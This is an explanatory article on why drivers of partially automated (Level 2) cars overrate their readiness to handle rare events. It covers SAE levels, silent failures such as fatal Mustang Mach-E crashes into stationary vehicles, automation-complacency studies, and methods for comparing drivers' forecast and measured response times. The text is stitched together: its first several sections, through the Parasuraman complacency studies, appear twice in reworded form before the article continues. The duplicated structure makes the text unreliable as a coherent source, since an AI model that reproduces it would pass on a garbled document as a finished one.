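# Drivers' overconfidence in their ability to respond to rare events in partially automated cars

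## What partial automation asks of the driver, and why success breeds false security

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and steps in when the system cannot handle a situation. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) maintained by the standards body SAE International. Ford's BlueCruise is one such system. These systems handle nearly all of the distance they cover without help, so the driver mostly just watches. Drivers tend to overestimate how ready they are to respond when the system does need help, and long trouble-free use strengthens that belief. Psychologists had worked out most of the reasons by the early 1990s from studies of process plants and simulated cockpits, long before such cars were on sale.

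### Level 2, Level 3 and the missing warning

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides moment-to-moment driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but there are some events it cannot recognise or respond to, so the driver must also watch for and respond to these. The driver also decides whether the road and weather suit the system, and immediately takes back the whole task whenever necessary. Carmakers acknowledge this in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, which describes the driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

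An SAE level defines a person's role regardless of how they behave, so someone who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. The manufacturer assigns the level, and nobody can work it out by observing the car. A Level 2 car on a good motorway may drive for an hour just as a Level 3 car would, and the person at the wheel has little except the manual and the dashboard display to tell the two apart.

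In conditional automation (Level 3), the person no longer has to watch the road while the system is driving. The system does all of the driving, including detecting objects and events, within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for). When it nears a limit or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. SAE expects this signal to come early enough for the person to respond properly, and an earlier edition of its standard (SAE International, 2016) had the system keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must still notice some failures, such as a broken suspension part, because they might not trigger a request.

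China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, SAE's term for Level 3 and above, was approved in June. Meanwhile, driver assistance is spreading beyond the motorway. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is starting early access to a point-to-point system in selected Californian cities in December 2026, and city streets have far more of the events a supervising driver must catch.

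At Level 2 a failure can be silent, so the driver must notice it without any warning. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. Ford designed the cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for nothing at that speed endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned of other limits but did not mention this one. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it judges a collision to be imminent, might still act, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to activate for a stationary target at high speed in the dark. In early 2024, two of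 these cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died.

In a case like this, no part of the car fails. The car holds its lane and speed as it did for the previous thousand kilometres, and the only sign of trouble is that it does not start to brake. To notice this, the driver has to know roughly where the car would normally have started to slow and see that it has passed that point. A driver who trusts the car will probably also wait a moment for it to act.

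Waiting even a second to see whether the car will brake can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h, or 33 metres a second, approaches a stopped vehicle that becomes visible at 200 metres. If nobody acts, they collide in six seconds. The driver spends the first two looking at the navigation screen. If she reacts as soon as she looks up, takes one second to get to the brake and then brakes hard (8 metres per second squared), she stops with about 30 metres to spare. If she first waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she hits the stopped vehicle at about 24 km/h. A takeover request would have interrupted her glance at the screen and removed any doubt about whether she needed to act.

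Level 2 cars do sound some alarms, but SAE's position is that a warning does not change the driver's role, so a driver who waits for one has misunderstood that role. In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on process plants, Bainbridge (1983) advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because automatic control can camouflage a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control. Lane centring that steadily compensates for a softening tyre would be the equivalent on the road.

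### Trusting the car and trusting oneself

Two beliefs that people often confuse can lead a driver to look away. One is overtrust, which *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research up to the early 2000s, defines as trust that exceeds what the system can do. The other is overconfidence, which here means drivers' belief that they themselves will notice a hazard and respond to it faster or better than they actually will.

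A driver can trust the car too much without being overconfident about taking over, or the reverse. One driver believes his car will stop for anything, but readily admits that he would be slow to take over if it did not. Another has read about the stationary-vehicle problem and does not trust the car to handle it, but answers messages on the motorway anyway because she is sure she would look up in time. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, single out something close to her belief as the worse case, in which a driver is convinced of being able to avoid a danger in time even with no hands on the wheel.

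The best evidence that trust in automation and self-confidence are separate attitudes comes from a study in which John Lee and Neville Moray had operators run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The plant had three controllers, each of which the operators could leave on automatic or work by hand. As faults came and went, the operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. According to Lee and See's account of Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, trust was specific to each controller and statistically independent of self-confidence. Both were needed to explain whether operators chose automatic or manual control. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to choose automatic. In the dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation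 to automation* (1992), Lee fitted a model that tracked both ratings over time and allowed for individual bias. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers.

Lee and Moray's operators rated their confidence in running the plant by hand, and the confident ones switched the automation off. That link between self-confidence and manual control may well not hold for drivers. An overconfident driver overrates her ability to resume, without preparation, a task she has stopped doing, and that belief makes her comfortable leaving the system on and looking elsewhere. Self-confidence and trust in the automation are probably still independent of each other on the road. People seem inclined to favour themselves over automation. Lee and See, for example, cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in their own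 performance than in the automation's, although the experimenters had built the automation from the participants' own behaviour and the two performed identically.

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues recorded an example of the second belief in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*. They filmed twelve drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on public roads in England, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. One participant wondered aloud whether the car would take an exit and let it try, hands hovering by the wheel. A small steering input then switched Autopilot off. The driver did not notice, and for a while nobody was steering. When the car failed to leave the carriageway, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". This is a single incident, but it shows that a driver can openly doubt the car and still overestimate their own control over it.

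Overtrust in the system and overconfidence in one's own ability to respond may need different remedies. Telling drivers where the system fails may cure overtrust, but it gives an overconfident driver no reason to change. It might even increase overconfidence, if drivers mistake knowing the system's weak spots for being ready for them.

### Watching a machine that works

A driver who fully intends to watch the road may still fail to do it. Drawing on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. She concluded that people cannot do the job of watching for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Plants tried to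 force operators to pay attention by making them log the readings, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour figure for watching a dial can't be applied directly to driving, because traffic gives the eyes more to do. But the event the driver is there to handle almost never happens, and Bainbridge also argued that operators stop monitoring effectively once the automation has run acceptably for a long period.

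Bainbridge's other argument concerns what happens after an operator notices a failure. Operators in the plants she described came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can rely only on what they already know. For a driver, that knowledge is called situation awareness, and it covers what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Manual skills also fade without use, and takeovers tend to come in unusual conditions that call for more skill than average. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

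Much Level 2 automation would fail that rule if it were applied strictly. A carmaker could fairly reply that ordinary drivers deal with sudden hazards in a second or two every day. But those drivers already know what is happening on the road because they are driving, and it is disputed whether a driver who is supervising the automation still does.

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the first experiment to measure this problem, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched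 between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency, meaning that people check a system less because they have had no reason to check it.

Lee and See quote low detection rates from another 1993 study by the same three researchers. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures and the rest caught 18.7%, so even the better group missed nearly half. Oddly, the people with more complacent attitudes monitored better, which should make an assessor wary of inferring behaviour from what drivers say about automation in general.

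When monitoring was the participants' only task in the 1993 experiment, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. A defender of Level 2 could argue that because the driver officially has one task, complacency is a problem of drivers who break the rules. I think this is half right, and it correctly focuses on whether drivers take up secondary tasks (anything other than driving, such as using a phone).

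## What partial automation asks of the driver, and why success breeds false security

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and steps in when the system cannot handle a situation. Engineers call it Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) maintained by the standards body SAE International. Ford's BlueCruise is one example. These systems handle nearly all of the distance they cover without help, so the driver mostly just watches. Drivers tend to overestimate how ready they are to step in when something rare happens, and long trouble-free use strengthens their confidence. Psychologists had worked out most of the reasons by the early 1990s by studying process plants and simulated cockpits, long before such cars were on sale.

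### Level 2, Level 3 and the missing warning

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it does only part of the detecting and responding because there are some events it cannot recognise or handle. The driver has to do the rest, decide whether the road and weather suit the system, and take back the whole task immediately when necessary. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation, likewise expects the driver to be always ready to take control "with or without warning". By the rule of thumb in Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

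An SAE level describes the role a person is supposed to perform, so someone who stops watching is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. The manufacturer assigns the level, and nobody can work it out by observing the car. On a good motorway, a Level 2 car may drive for an hour just as a Level 3 car would, and the person at the wheel has little except the manual and the dashboard display to tell them apart.

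In conditional automation (Level 3), the system does all of the driving, including detecting hazards, within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for), and the person need not watch. When the system nears a limit or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control, which SAE expects to come early enough for a proper response. In an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must still notice some faults, such as a broken suspension part, that might not trigger a request.

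China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, SAE's term for Level 3 and above, was approved in June. Meanwhile, driver assistance is spreading beyond the motorway. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is starting early access to a point-to-point system in selected Californian cities in December 2026, and supervising drivers have to catch far more events on city streets than on motorways.

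At Level 2 a failure can be silent, so the driver must notice it without a warning. For example, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford did this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking unnecessarily at that speed endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned of other limits but did not mention this one. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, might still act, though Ford told investigators that it would not expect it to activate for a stationary target at high speed in the dark. Two of these cars hit stationary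 vehicles at more than 70 mph in early 2024, and three people died.

In a case like this, the car holds its lane and speed as it did for the previous thousand kilometres. Nothing has broken, and the only sign of trouble is that the car doesn't start braking. To notice, the driver has to know roughly where it would normally have started to slow and see that it has passed that point. A driver who trusts the car will probably also wait a moment for it to brake.

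That moment can determine whether the driver stops in time. Suppose a car at 120 km/h, or 33 metres a second, approaches a stopped vehicle that becomes visible at 200 metres. This leaves a time budget of six seconds before the collision if nobody acts. The driver is looking at the navigation screen for the first two. If she reacts as soon as she looks up, takes one second to get to the brake and then brakes hard (8 metres per second squared), she stops with about 30 metres to spare. If she first waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she hits the stopped vehicle at about 24 km/h. A takeover request would have interrupted her glance and made clear that she had to act.

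Level 2 cars do sound some alarms, but under SAE's definitions a warning does not change the driver's role, so a driver who waits for one has misunderstood that role. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is past controlling. Bainbridge therefore advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". On the road, lane centring could similarly hide a softening tyre by steadily compensating for it.

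### Trusting the car and trusting oneself

Drivers can look away because they trust the car too much or because they overestimate their own abilities, and people often confuse the two. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of the research up to the early 2000s, define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Overconfident drivers expect to notice a hazard and respond to it faster or better than they actually will.

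A driver can trust the car too much without being overconfident about taking over from it, and the reverse is also possible. One driver believes his car will stop for anything, but would admit that he would be slow to take over if it did not. Another has read about the problem with stationary vehicles and does not trust her car to handle it, yet she answers messages on the motorway because she is sure she would look up in time. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) identifies a belief close to hers as the worse case, in which a driver is convinced they could avoid a danger in time even with no hands on the wheel.

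The best evidence that trust in automation and self-confidence are separate attitudes comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. John Lee and Neville Moray had operators run the plant with three controllers, each of which could be left on automatic or worked by hand. As faults came and went, the operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and See report that in Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, trust was specific to each controller and statistically independent of self-confidence. Both were needed to explain what the operators did. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use automatic control. In the dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee fitted a model that followed both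 ratings over time and allowed for individual bias. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers.

Lee and Moray's operators tended to switch the automation off when they were confident in running the plant by hand, but this link may well not hold for drivers. An overconfident driver overrates her ability to suddenly resume a task she has stopped doing, and that belief makes her comfortable leaving the system on and looking elsewhere. Trust in the automation and self-confidence are probably still independent of each other on the road. People do seem inclined to favour themselves when comparing their ability with the automation's. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation, although the automation copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

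For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed twelve drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on public roads in England, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. One participant wondered aloud whether the car would take an exit and let it try, hands hovering by the wheel. A small steering input then switched Autopilot off, but the driver did not notice and kept both hands off the wheel with the car in manual mode. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". This is a single incident, but it shows that a driver who openly doubts the car can still be overconfident about their own control over it.

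This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Telling drivers where the system fails may correct their overtrust in it, but gives drivers who are overconfident in their own ability to respond no reason to change. It might even make them more overconfident, if they feel prepared for failures because they know where to expect them.

### Watching a machine that works

A driver who fully intends to watch the road may still fail to do it. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth reported in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. She also doubted that attention could be forced.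 A classic method was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Half an hour should not be used directly as a design limit for driving, because traffic gives the eyes more to do than a dial does. But the event the driver is there to handle almost never happens, and Bainbridge also argued that operators stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time.

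A driver who notices a failure still has to respond to it. Bainbridge reported that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only what they already know. For a driver, this knowledge is called situation awareness, and it covers what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Manual skills also fade without use, and takeovers tend to come in unusual conditions that call for more skill than average. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

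Much of Level 2 automation would be unacceptable if that rule were applied strictly. A carmaker could fairly point out that ordinary drivers deal with sudden hazards every day, but they do so while driving, when they are already aware of what is happening on the road. Whether a driver who is supervising the automation still has that awareness is disputed.

The first experimental evidence of this problem came ten years later. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. Its reliability was constant in one condition, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high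 every ten minutes in the other. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency, meaning that people check a system less when it has given them no reason to check.

Lee and See cite low detection rates from another 1993 study by the same three researchers. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants who scored as prone to complacency on a questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Surprisingly, the participants with more complacent attitudes monitored better, which should make assessors wary of inferring how drivers will behave from what they say about automation in general.

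In the 1993 experiment, participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. A Level 2 driver also officially has only one task, which could mean that complacency affects only drivers who break the rules. But field measurements of attention give little reason to assume that drivers will avoid secondary tasks, such as using a phone, over months of commuting rather than a few half-hour sessions. Experience does not prevent complacency either. Parasuraman's group got the same findings when it repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots, and later with infrequent faults. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it.

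By then, Moray had come to doubt that complacency was the right word. Checking takes effort and failures are rare, so checking seldom may be sensible. This seems fair for a plant operator who knows the failure rate, but a driver has to estimate it from the failures they notice, which depend on how often they check. Lee found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Lee and See point out that people may look less often at automation they trust highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If the car drifts over the lane line and corrects itself while the driver is reading a message, the driver's opinion of the car does not change.

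### Why a clean record teaches so little

Experience does little to correct a driver's overconfidence, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a critical failure occurs on average once per 20,000 km, and the driver is looking away 20% of the time, independently of when failures occur. A failure then happens while the driver is looking away once per 100,000 km on average. Someone who drives 20,000 km a year should expect 0.2 such failures a year and, if they occur at random, has a chance of $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, of going a year without one.

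That 82% includes the roughly 37% of all years in which the car has no critical failure and the driver learns to trust it. In the other 45%, the car fails at least once, but only while the driver happens to be looking. If we assume for simplicity that a driver who is looking always copes, this driver learns from experience to expect to catch every failure, and becomes overconfident. In the remaining 18% of years, at least one critical failure happens while the driver isn't looking.

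A clean year is also weak evidence of how attentive the driver is. If the car needs the driver to respond to one rare event a year, someone who looks away 5% of the time has a 95% chance of a clean year, and someone who looks away 20% of the time has an 80% chance. A driver who thinks she is equally likely to be either should, after a clean year, raise her estimate that she is the more attentive kind from 50% to about 54%. Most people would raise it much more. Among 100,000 drivers who look away 20% of the time, about 20,000 a year would be looking away when the event happened, a pattern that a manufacturer or regulator could see but a single driver could not.

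If the system becomes ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes in response and looks away 40% of the time, twice as often as before, the system will fail while the driver is looking away once per 500,000 km. The car is then five times safer rather than ten. The chance of a year without such a coincidence is now 96%, so the driver gets even less feedback about the danger of looking away. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants, where the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

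Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Drivers may look up when traffic thickens, which would lower the risk. They may also look away most on an open road at a steady speed, which is where a stationary vehicle comes as the worst surprise. Nor does every averted glance end in a crash. Better numbers would change the percentages, but a driver would still need many years at the wheel to learn from experience what an assessor has to find out beforehand:

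1. Do drivers of this car overrate their own readiness, and by how much?
2. What do they do when the rare event comes, with a warning and without one, and how long do they take?
3. How does their attention change over weeks and months of use?
4. Where does the design depend on a ready driver?
5. Does the driver monitoring system (the sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive) detect the inattention that matters, and how should one set it up and test it?
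6. When it does detect inattention, do drivers change what they do?
7. Which measures other than monitoring would make the car depend less on the driver's readiness?
8. What happens to crashes, and what do the rules require?

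## Measuring whether drivers overrate their own readiness

An assessor can test whether drivers overrate their readiness by asking each driver how quickly they would respond to a hazard, presenting that hazard without warning, and comparing the two times. Researchers have rarely done this with automated cars. They have usually asked drivers about their awareness or capability, which can show that drivers misjudge themselves but not by how many seconds. Anyone who needs that figure for a particular car will probably have to run the test.

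### Comparing a forecast with a response

A test could run as follows:

1. Choose one hazard and define what counts as a response. For example, the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, and the automation fails silently. The clock starts when the stationary vehicle becomes visible. It stops when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%, two of the thresholds that Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024) used in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*.
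2. A week before the drive, ask drivers for their forecasts in a questionnaire that covers a dozen situations, so that they cannot tell which one to expect.
3. Invite them to drive for some other reason, such as rating the comfort of the ride. Let the automation work perfectly for at least 20 minutes, about as long as complacency took to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation.
4. Stage the hazard once. Record when the driver's eyes reach it, when the driver first steers or brakes, and whether the car hits anything.
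5. Subtract each driver's forecast from their measured time. A positive gap means that the driver was slower than they expected.
6. Put a similar group of drivers through the same hazard in manual driving.
7. Tell everyone afterwards what the test was for.

Researchers have to calculate the gap for each driver because an average can hide it. In the earlier example, a stopped vehicle becomes visible at 200 metres to a driver travelling at 120 km/h, who must start braking hard within 3.9 seconds to stop in time. The table gives invented results for five drivers, in seconds from the moment the vehicle becomes visible.

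| Driver | Forecast | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| E | 1.5 | 4.2 | +2.7 |

These drivers are realistic on average, with a mean forecast and a mean response of 2.1 seconds, but driver E hits the stopped vehicle at about 44 km/h after expecting to brake with 2.4 seconds to spare. That is long enough to read a short message, so her belief that she has this margin probably affects how long she is willing to look away. As well as the average, an assessor should report the spread of the gaps between forecast and response and the share of drivers who missed the deadline.

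Researchers often report a correlation between judgement and performance instead. This is a number from −1 to 1 that shows whether the drivers who expect to be quicker than the others really are. For the five drivers above, it is −0.3. A correlation cannot reveal an error that all drivers share, because it would still be 1 if every driver took exactly one second longer than forecast.

A single response is also partly luck. Driver E may have been checking her mirror at the wrong moment, and researchers can't surprise her the same way twice to see whether her response was typical. They can instead ask each driver for a second forecast, a response time they would beat in nine out of ten such events. If these forecasts are accurate, about 4 drivers in a group of 40 will be slower than their own limit. If 12 are slower, the group is overconfident, since with accurate forecasts 12 or more drivers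 would miss their limits less than once in a thousand tests.

Some drivers may not respond before the collision. Leaving them out because they have no response time would make the group look better than it is. The assessor should count them as missing the deadline, since they took longer than the time budget. The assessor should also report the median response time, which does not require an exact time for the slowest drivers.

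Comparison with the manual group shows how much of the gap comes from the automation. Suppose that drivers in both groups typically predict they will respond in 1.5 seconds, but take 1.9 seconds when driving manually and 2.8 seconds when supervising. The gaps are 0.4 and 1.3 seconds, so automation accounts for 0.9 seconds of the supervising drivers' gap. A designer might hope to remove those 0.9 seconds by changing the system. A regulator deciding how much time drivers need should allow for the full 1.3 seconds, because a late response is just as dangerous whatever caused it.

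### What to ask the driver

A driver's predicted reaction time can be compared directly with the measured one. However, few people know what 1.5 seconds feels like, so some of the gap between the two may come from misjudging time rather than from misjudging themselves. It may help to show drivers still pictures of the approach, taken at regular intervals, and ask them to pick the first one at which their foot would be on the brake.

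The question also has to specify what the driver is doing when the hazard appears. A driver who answers "one second" may be right about how quickly she responds when she is watching the road, and wrong only about how often she watches it. It is better to ask how quickly she would respond at a random moment on her usual motorway journey, with the system on, while she is doing whatever she normally does.

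Rated situation awareness is a different measure, which an assessor can check by pausing the simulator, blanking the screen and asking where the other vehicles are. But a driver who knows what is around the car will not necessarily respond quickly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), higher awareness was associated with faster immediate reactions to a takeover request, such as looking back at the road. However, it did little more to explain takeover time once the analysis accounted for drivers' spare capacity (how far their capability exceeded the task's demands). Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) likewise found only low to moderate correlations between measures of awareness and correct decisions.

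One reason may be that drivers regain awareness in stages. According to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published by the UK government, drivers notice things soon after a takeover request but take longer to understand the situation more fully, between 3 and 20 seconds depending on the study. A driver may brake for a stopped vehicle before knowing whether the next lane is free. A driver who rates her awareness highly because she has seen the vehicle ahead could therefore be ready to brake but not to swerve.

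Awareness scores also have no natural pass mark. *When is more actually better?*, a position paper based on interviews with experts, points out that researchers usually treat a higher score as safer, which does not show whether any given score is safe. The paper explores whether a fixed standard is possible. Until there is one, a designer can use awareness ratings to compare two displays, but not to show a regulator that drivers are ready enough.

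Readiness is probably closest to the belief that drivers act on, because it concerns whether they would cope. Researchers can check this belief by asking drivers how many of 100 takeover events they would get through without a collision, then comparing the answers with results from a test. They can't do the same with a 1 to 5 rating of a statement such as "I am ready to take over", because no rating is the correct one. Suppose that 40 drivers give an average answer of 95, and 28 of them (70%) avoid the collision in the test. Given the size of the group, the true share is probably between 56% and 84%, well below the 95% that the drivers expected.

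An assessor can ask all three questions but should report the answers separately. Liang and colleagues averaged responses to five statements about anticipation, reaction, speed adjustment, lane changing and keeping a safe distance into one capability score. Only one of the five is about responding promptly. A driver who is confident about changing lanes but realistic about being slow to respond could therefore get the same score as one who doubts their lane changing but wrongly believes they respond quickly. Only the second driver has the kind of overconfidence that matters when a stopped vehicle appears.

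General questions about trust are an even poorer substitute. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, which covers users of partial automation, unexpectedly found that trust in the systems did not appear to influence drivers' experiences and attention. This fits the evidence from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant study that trust and self-confidence are separate attitudes.

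### How well ordinary drivers judge themselves

Drivers overrated their skill long before cars were partially automated. The best-known evidence is Svenson's *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), in which 93% of the American students surveyed and 69% of the Swedish students put themselves in the more skilful half of their group. Only half of each group can belong there, so at least 43% of the Americans and 19% of the Swedes were wrong.

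This result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Nobody tested the students' driving, so we can't tell which of them were wrong. They may also have defined skill differently, so a cautious driver and a quick one could each be the better driver by their own standard. A driver who is better than most can still be too slow for a particular hazard. The students' answers show that drivers tend to favour themselves in comparisons, but not how an individual would respond to a stopped vehicle.

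Horrey, Lesch and Garabet compared drivers' judgements of their performance with their actual performance in *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*. Forty people, half aged 18 to 34 and half aged 55 to 82, drove a minivan around a closed track less than a kilometre long. They had to time their approach to large clocks beside the road and stop as quickly as possible when a traffic light changed. In two of the three 15-minute blocks, they also added up numbers over a hand-held or hands-free phone. After each block, they rated how well they had done on each task.

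The phone task made their driving worse. Average braking response time, measured from when the light changed, rose from 0.88 seconds to 0.96 with the hand-held phone and 0.94 with the hands-free one. The share of required stops in which drivers overran the line or failed to stop rose from 26% to 48% with either phone. Horrey and colleagues then compared each driver's estimate of how much their performance had dropped with the actual drop. The correlations for the whole group ranged from −0.38 to 0.16, and those for braking response time were close to zero. Only the −0.38 correlation, for stopping errors with the hands-free phone, was statistically significant. It meant that drivers who thought their performance had dropped least tended to have the largest increases in stopping errors.

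Some of this mismatch may be noise. The light changed on 37.5% of trials, so if each lap was one trial, drivers made only about three stops in each eight-lap block. Comparing three stops with three others gives only a rough measure of how much one person slowed down, which weakens any correlation. The differences between groups are even less certain. Older men judged their slower braking with the hand-held phone well, with a correlation of 0.82, while among younger men the correlation for stopping errors with the hands-free phone was −0.91, but each of these groups had only about ten people. Of the 30 correlations Horrey and colleagues reported, four were significant, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two.

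Even so, the drivers gave their ratings straight after driving, when they had just seen themselves overrun the line, which is much easier than forecasting a rare event. An earlier study, Lesch and Hancock's *Driving performance during concurrent cell-phone use* (2004), used ratings from before the drive. It compared drivers' confidence in dealing with distraction with how well they stopped for a traffic light while doing a memory task. According to Horrey and colleagues, confidence had little connection with performance among women, and the mismatch was greatest among older drivers. Lesch and Hancock suggested aiming education about distraction particularly at women, while Horrey and colleagues picked out young men. An assessor should probably not rely on either result to decide which drivers to test.

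Both studies show that drivers can get noticeably worse without knowing how much worse. Neither asked drivers to estimate their response times in seconds, so neither shows how far they overrated their speed of response. The finding probably carries over to partial automation, where it may be more of a problem. A distracted driver in an ordinary car may notice the car wandering or a gap closing too fast. Lane centring and cruise control remove many of those signs, so the driver of a Level 2 car can be just as distracted and see nothing wrong.

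The size of the effect that Horrey and colleagues found does not carry over to takeovers, where response times vary far more. Their drivers' responses slowed by less than a tenth of a second on average, or about a metre of travel at the track's top speed of 48 km/h, which nobody could be expected to notice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Drivers might more easily notice being several seconds late, but only if they had enough takeovers to learn from.

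### Tests with automated driving

In the study closest to this question, George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. They published the experiment in *Applied Ergonomics*, and Downes (2025) describes it in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*. Participants rated their own situation awareness, and the researchers recorded how far they travelled before reacting to hazards. Some hazards could be anticipated, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, while others came as a surprise, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

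People using automation rated their awareness higher than people driving manually did, but travelled significantly further before reacting to both types of hazard. The group that rated itself more aware was therefore less prepared. Six kilometres takes only six minutes at 60 km/h, so it seems drivers can misjudge their readiness well before months of trouble-free use make them complacent.

The result does not show how much any driver overrated their reactions. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes the drivers as overestimating both their awareness and their "readiness to respond", but it reports only ratings of awareness. Drivers who did not have to steer may also have had more time to look around, so they could have been right to feel that they had seen more.

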